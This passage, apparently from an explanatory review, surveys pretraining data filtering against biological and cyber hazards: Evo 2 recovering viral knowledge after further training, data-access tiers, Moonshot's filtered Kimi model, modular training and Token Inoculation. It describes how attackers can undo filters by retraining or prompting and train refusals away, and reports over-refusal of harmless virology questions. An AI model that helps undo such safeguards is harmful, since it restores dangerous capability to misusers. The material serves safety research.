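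Evo 2 can still help to design viruses of the kind it trained on. *Evo 2*, an update from the Arc Institute, which led the project, reports that 16 of 285 bacteriophages designed with a further-trained version of the model worked in the laboratory. By contrast, the update describes the model's attempts at proteins from disease-causing viruses as "effectively random".

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well the effects of Evo 2's data filtering last after further training. They further trained the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, then tested it on 12 others. As a control, they trained another copy on bacteriophage genomes. The table gives median perplexity, where lower is better and a model that gave all four DNA letters equal probability would score 4.

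| Further training | The 110 training viruses | The 12 unseen viruses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The model learned the viruses it trained on, but there is only weak evidence that it learned about others. With only 12 unseen genomes, the difference between its score of 3.55 and the control's 3.73 was not statistically significant. Another test measured how well the models could identify mutations that help the Covid virus escape antibodies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model trained on human viruses scored 0.59, compared with about 0.5 for the others and 0.8 for a specialised tool.

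Black's team had no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data to compare with. Without one, nobody can tell whether 3.55 is close to full recovery or far from it, or how much of the original weakness came from filtering. Viral genomes may be hard to predict even for a model trained on them. Training an unfiltered version would have meant repeating a run of 2.4 trillion tokens.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, ran a larger set of tests on the same version of Evo 2. They trained it on all but one species in a genus, a group of closely related species, and then tested it on the missing one. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, it predicted that species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. The test was much harder when they left out a whole genus. After 1,000 steps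 on other papillomaviruses, perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20%, and in the herpesvirus family it did not fall significantly even after 2,000 steps.

They also argue that Evo 2 had learned about viruses despite the filter. A simple formula fitted to its internal activity predicted the effects of viral mutations with a correlation of 0.159, about as well as an ESM-2 model that had trained on viruses. But the formula was fitted using 5,600 measurements of viral mutations, and the ESM-2 model is not closely matched to Evo 2. The same method achieved roughly two-thirds of that correlation with an ordinary language model that had not trained on DNA sequences, so much of the result may come from the measurements.

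### Controlling the data instead of the model

Filtering can't protect an open-weight model from someone who has the removed data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting access to the most dangerous data before it reaches developers or attackers. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what a model might learn from it.

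| Level | Examples of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Measurements of host range in families that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove who they are |
| 3 | Measurements of transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
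| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced versions of these traits, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing facility and take away only checked results. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The team would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a major outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

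The rules would cover only newly created data, so they would not have prevented the $79 recovery, which used sequences that are already public. Bloomfield's team assumes that the most dangerous abilities will depend on detailed measurements of how viruses behave, many of which nobody has made yet.

The evidence for that bet is mixed. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well viruses function. In the protein study, public sequences were enough to restore mutation prediction to the baseline's level, but that level was low, so better measurements could still improve it a lot. Adding 13 sets of viral measurements to the 122 harmless ones raised the filtered model's correlation only from 0.214 to 0.236. But 13 sets is a small amount of data, and we can't tell from this result what thousands of them would do.

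Maiwald, who also worked on the proposal and on the Evo 2 test with Black, is more encouraged by how little the protein models learned about one virus family from data on the others. If that holds for better models, withholding data on a newly studied family could keep those models from performing well on it. Wei's results suggest that the restriction would have to cover at least the whole genus, since data on a virus's closest relatives can quickly make up for missing data on the virus itself.

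## What is done and known at frontier scale

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 described which species they had left out of the training data and tested what the models could no longer do. Developers of large language models rarely publish as much, although many filter their data.

### What developers disclose

Reflection's Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, is a typical case. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes most of the training in great detail but covers safety filtering in a single paragraph. Reflection removed duplicates, personal data and material unsuitable for work, and left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filters. No step seems to have targeted dangerous biology.

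Beam's test scores fit that interpretation. One test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. Beam got 61% of the questions exactly right, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Its score was the highest of 13 open-weight models, though the top five were within a point of each other. Beam ranked eighth in general molecular biology.

Reflection still rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", because the company asks only whether a model adds to the danger from comparable open-weight models. Under that standard, developers have little reason to remove knowledge that their competitors' models already contain.

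Other large developers are similarly brief. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from 2025, mentions removing hazardous biosecurity text with filters the company had built for GPT-4o. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists "safety filtering" as a step in preparing the data, and Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a general clean-up much like Beam's. None of the three gives the amount of dangerous text removed or the effect on the model's dangerous capabilities.

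Anthropic has published measured effects of filtering for research models, but not for a released model such as Claude Opus 5.

### A released model with and without security data

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an exception. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

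In the test Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model gets the source code and a compiled copy of a program such as the Linux kernel, plus a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in it. The model succeeds if, within three attempts, it can make the program run arbitrary code with the usual defences switched on.

Allowing three attempts hides part of the effect. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of s would imply a success rate per attempt of

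p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/3)

This gives 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one, a fall of about a fifth. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only an illustration. However the figures are interpreted, the released model is still very good at writing exploits, and Baptista adds that it outperformed its predecessor.

The filter may have had so little effect because Moonshot applied it late. According to Maier, Moonshot removed the data from midtraining and reinforcement learning, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. The model therefore probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that filtering is much less effective when it starts this late.

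Ordinary programming practice could also explain much of what remained. Moonshot's two scores can't separate these causes. Neither Baptista nor Maier gives the number of tasks, which is needed to calculate a margin of error. They also don't give a matching pair of scores for ordinary programming, which would show how much the filter reduced that ability.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is an independent test of how much skill remained after filtering. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the filtered model, was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

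Moonshot said it wanted only to keep its open weights from extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it describes the model as behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That is consistent with AISI's finding that open-weight models still trail closed ones at hacking by roughly the four to seven months it estimated in July. A mild filter might lengthen the delay a little and give defenders more time to fix their software, but it does not keep the skill from anyone for long.

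### Can a filter spare useful science?

In biology, the main dispute is about how much harmless knowledge an effective filter would have to remove. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has publicly explained why the company does not rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. The employee said that removing only text directly about such weapons had fairly small effects, and that broader filters gave mixed results. Making a model unhelpful to a weapon-maker would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists.

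The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research online. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs, because it can update them when attackers find a new trick. The company had reportedly filtered some weapons-related text from the training data of Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the level at which stricter safeguards apply, but could not show conclusively that the model was below that level.

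A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that their own fairly simple filter had worked well, and that outsiders would need more details before drawing conclusions from Anthropic's experience. They would need to know how much knowledge of neighbouring subjects the models lost, whether the filter was a word list or something more careful, and whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from nearby fields. They would also need to know whether the tests resembled exams or real work, and whether anyone ran the full experiment or only extrapolated from a simpler one.

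Both accounts could be accurate, because they apply different standards. O'Brien's team tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions, which a model can answer without the specialist papers that a vaccine researcher depends on. Anthropic wanted assurance that a far more capable model could not help a weapon-maker even when it had search tools. To settle the matter, someone would have to train large models with progressively broader filters and measure how much dangerous ability and research-level biology each one loses. No developer has published such measurements for a frontier model.

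A company that runs its own models could avoid part of the trade-off by offering two versions. Most users would get the filtered model, and only registered scientists would get a copy trained further on the removed text. This makes sense if few people need the specialist knowledge, but the company would have to decide who qualifies and guard the second version against theft.

A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team wrote in the autumn of 2026 that the paper had been too optimistic about filtering training data for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain a filtered model or put the missing text in its prompt. The same researcher also withdrew the argument that a model adds little for people who could find the documents themselves, because AI agents now greatly speed up work that their users already know how to do.

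### Cheaper ways to make the comparison

A developer can learn what a filter does to a frontier model without training the model twice. One way is branching. The developer trains a single model on filtered data and copies it, then trains one copy on the removed text mixed with ordinary text and the other on ordinary text alone. If each branch takes 2% of the original compute, the comparison adds 4% to the compute for the run instead of 100%. The drawback is that one copy is trained on the dangerous text late and in concentrated form, so it may not learn the same things as it would from text scattered through pretraining.

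Roland and colleagues tried two kinds of branching with models of 800 million parameters. In one, they adjusted all the parameters of each copy. In the other, called LoRA, they froze the shared model and trained a small set of extra parameters for each specialist subject. Both came close to matching models trained from the start on the right selection of text. However, the specialist text was only 1% as large as the general text, and branching might not match those models as closely for a bigger subject.

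Another method is to build the comparison into the network. In ordinary training, any batch of text can change any parameter. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits the change according to the label on the text:

change in parameters = −step size × mask(label) × gradient

The mask is a list with a 1 or a 0 for each parameter. In the simplest version, the mask for virology text is 1 for a group of parameters reserved for virology and 0 for all others, so only the reserved group learns from that text. After training, the developer can delete that group, as Shilov and colleagues did in their experiment with Wikipedia's biology articles.

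### How a modular model works

Roland's version, called GRAM, adds separate parts to the network for each subject. A language model is a stack of layers, and every layer contains a block, the MLP, that transforms the numbers representing each token. GRAM keeps this block as a core and puts four smaller ones beside it, each a tenth of its size, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. These smaller blocks are the modules. The output of the whole arrangement is

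output = core(input) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(input)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Training the 800-million-parameter model works as follows:

1. When a batch contains general text, the core and the other shared parts of the network learn from it. In one such batch out of five, the software also turns on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.
2. When a batch contains virology, the core and the virology module process it together. The module always learns from it, but the shared parts learn from only about half of these batches.
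3. The software draws specialist text three or four times as often as it normally would, and cuts back on general text to keep the total compute the same.
4. After training, the developer turns a subject off by setting its m to 0 in every layer. This takes no further training.

Letting the shared parts learn from half of the virology batches makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but it also leaves the model with more virology knowledge when the module is off.

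At 800 million parameters, Roland and colleagues found that GRAM had about the same compute ratios as separately filtered models on general text, the subject kept and the subjects removed. The match also held in larger models, up to 5 billion parameters. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on the topics it kept, while filtered models scored 0.96 on both.

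How much compute GRAM saves depends on how many versions of the model a developer wants. With filtering, a developer needs five training runs to produce one general model and four others that each cover one extra subject. GRAM produces all five with the compute of one run, hence the fivefold saving. The modules also worked when several were turned on at once, although the team never trained them that way, so four modules can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions. The LoRA additions generally interfered with each other when the team combined them.

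A developer who wants only one version of a model saves nothing on training by making it modular. But a single modular run still shows roughly how the model performs with and without a subject, and almost no developer has published that comparison.

GRAM also works better when labels are missing. In the team's experiment with half the labels hidden, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A filter has to treat unlabelled text as harmless, whereas GRAM trains every part of the network on it. Roland's team thinks a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of what the network learns from unlabelled virology papers, but has not tested this directly. A module might absorb less from a kind of text it has never trained on, such as papers in another language.

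No one knows whether the separation would survive post-training. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might spread knowledge from a module into the shared parts, and Roland's experiments stopped before that stage. The team also expects adding modules to a company's training system to take significant effort. Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules, since users could turn them back on if they were only disabled.

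### Marking dangerous sentences instead of deleting them

Another method keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model but tries to control when the model uses it. *Mark, Don't Erase* introduces Token Inoculation, which puts a special marker before hazardous sentences. The researchers scored each sentence in the WMDP biology papers by whether its meaning was closer to manipulating organisms or to clinical care. They marked about 40% of the text, then trained finished models further on it.

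They then used 2,000 hazardous questions to train the model to give the hazardous answer when the marker came before it and to refuse when there was no marker. Since the company running the model never inserts the marker, users should get refusals. The researchers expect that learning the dangerous answers will make the model better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones.

The table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The two left-hand columns show results for multiple-choice questions, and the others show results for written answers. RMU is the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also tested.

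| Treatment | WMDP biology, correct | Harmless subjects, correct | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless virology questions refused | Answers to hazardous questions with usable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 79.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 30.1 | 6.9 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 | 94.7 | 48.2 | 3.5 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

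Token Inoculation reduced the model's usefulness on harmless subjects far less than refusal training alone did. RMU almost never refused, but it mostly gave wrong answers, which contained usable detail about twice as often. Even so, refusing 30% of harmless virology questions would make a model less useful to virologists.

To test their explanation, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a correlation of 0.54. This supports the explanation, but the correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained.

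The model scores 17.9% on a test where guessing gives 25% because it declines to answer, so Token Inoculation changes a propensity and leaves the capability in place. The researchers assume an attacker who can only send questions and read the output. Typing the marker into a question did not unlock the answers, and refusals rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But someone with the model's weights could probably train the refusals away, as people have done with other open-weight models. The method might suit a company that keeps its weights private, but it is no substitute for filtering in an open-weight release.

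### What a frontier study could look like

A useful study of filtering at larger scale would start with paired training runs at several model sizes, from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. The table gives compute estimates that assume 20 training tokens per parameter, the same chips and efficiency as in *Deep Ignorance*, and three random seeds for the smaller sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Chip-days per model | Models | Total chip-days |
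|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 3.4 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 340 | 6 | 2,000 |
| 30 billion | 600 billion | 3,000 | 2 | 6,100 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 33,700 | 2 | 67,500 |

The total is about 76,000 chip-days, or 1.3% of a frontier run of 6 million chip-days. At $5 per chip-hour it would cost about $9 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a leading AI company. The largest pair of models accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total, so replacing it with one modular run would nearly halve the cost. Each of the largest models would use about 1/180 as much compute as a frontier model.

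Before training the largest models, the researchers would publish a prediction based on the smaller ones. They would also have to state its margin of error, because otherwise they could explain almost any result afterwards. Suppose the compute ratio on security text is 0.60, 0.52, 0.45 and 0.39 at the four smaller sizes. The ratio falls by about 13% with each step up in size, so the prediction for 100 billion parameters is 0.34. A result of 0.50 would suggest that large models had started to make up for the missing text.

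A modular run could also help to settle the dispute about precision. One module would learn from text closely related to weapons, another from the rest of virology and a third from neighbouring biology. Researchers could turn off one, two or all three to compare narrow and broad filters in the same model, and measure how much research-level biology the model loses with each. Comparing the results with those of the filtered models lower on the ladder would show whether turning off a module is a fair substitute for filtering.

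All the models would then need the same post-training, including reinforcement learning on ordinary programming, because the models people use have all had post-training. The tests should include tasks for agents with tools as well as exam questions. For hacking, an agent could look for flaws planted in software written for the study. For biology, it could work out why an experiment on a harmless organism failed.

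Each agent would attempt the tasks alone, then with a fixed offline library that includes the removed documents, and then with open web search. The offline library is needed because researchers can't control what an agent finds on the web. If, working alone, the filtered model did much worse than the unfiltered one, but did almost as well with the library, filtering would offer little protection against an agent that can find the documents. If it still did much worse with the library, knowledge learned in training would be harder to replace than the sceptics expect.

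### The same tools in the hands of censors

Developers can use the methods that keep virology out of a model to keep out other subjects. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for making AI safe also serve censorship and manipulation. Of the methods they compare, filtering pretraining data takes the most money and expertise but has the deepest effect, because a model can't state a fact it didn't learn in pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it.

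According to press reports, Chinese companies remove politically "problematic" text from training data and build keyword lists to help them do so. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has compiled approved text for training models. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Western models avoid some topics when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text.

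Better training-data filters would be useful to censors, even if censors don't need safety research today. They already have keyword lists, and Ball and Hackemann themselves rate controls on a running model as much easier and cheaper than filtering. But a banned historical event has names, dates and places, which makes it more like virology than rudeness as something to filter, and a good classifier could find accounts of it that avoid the obvious keywords.

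Filtering is also as easy to undo for a censored subject as for a dangerous one. Anyone with an open-weight model can put the missing history into a prompt or train the model on it for a few dollars. But people have to know that something is missing before they look for it. They can infer from a refusal that there is something to find, but a model that never learned about a massacre may describe the year without mentioning it.

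Modular training could make selective censorship cheaper. A company could put a country's political history in a separate module and turn it off for users there, without paying to train a second model.

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, and they call for competition between models from different developers, better auditing, public education and more thought by researchers about how their work could be misused. If developers disclosed more about their filtering, including which subjects they remove, how much text that involves and what the model can no longer do, outsiders could check whether a filter described as protection against weapons had also removed politics. Publishing the removed documents or a detailed list of them would help anyone trying to rebuild the dangerous collection, so an independent auditor would have to inspect those in private.
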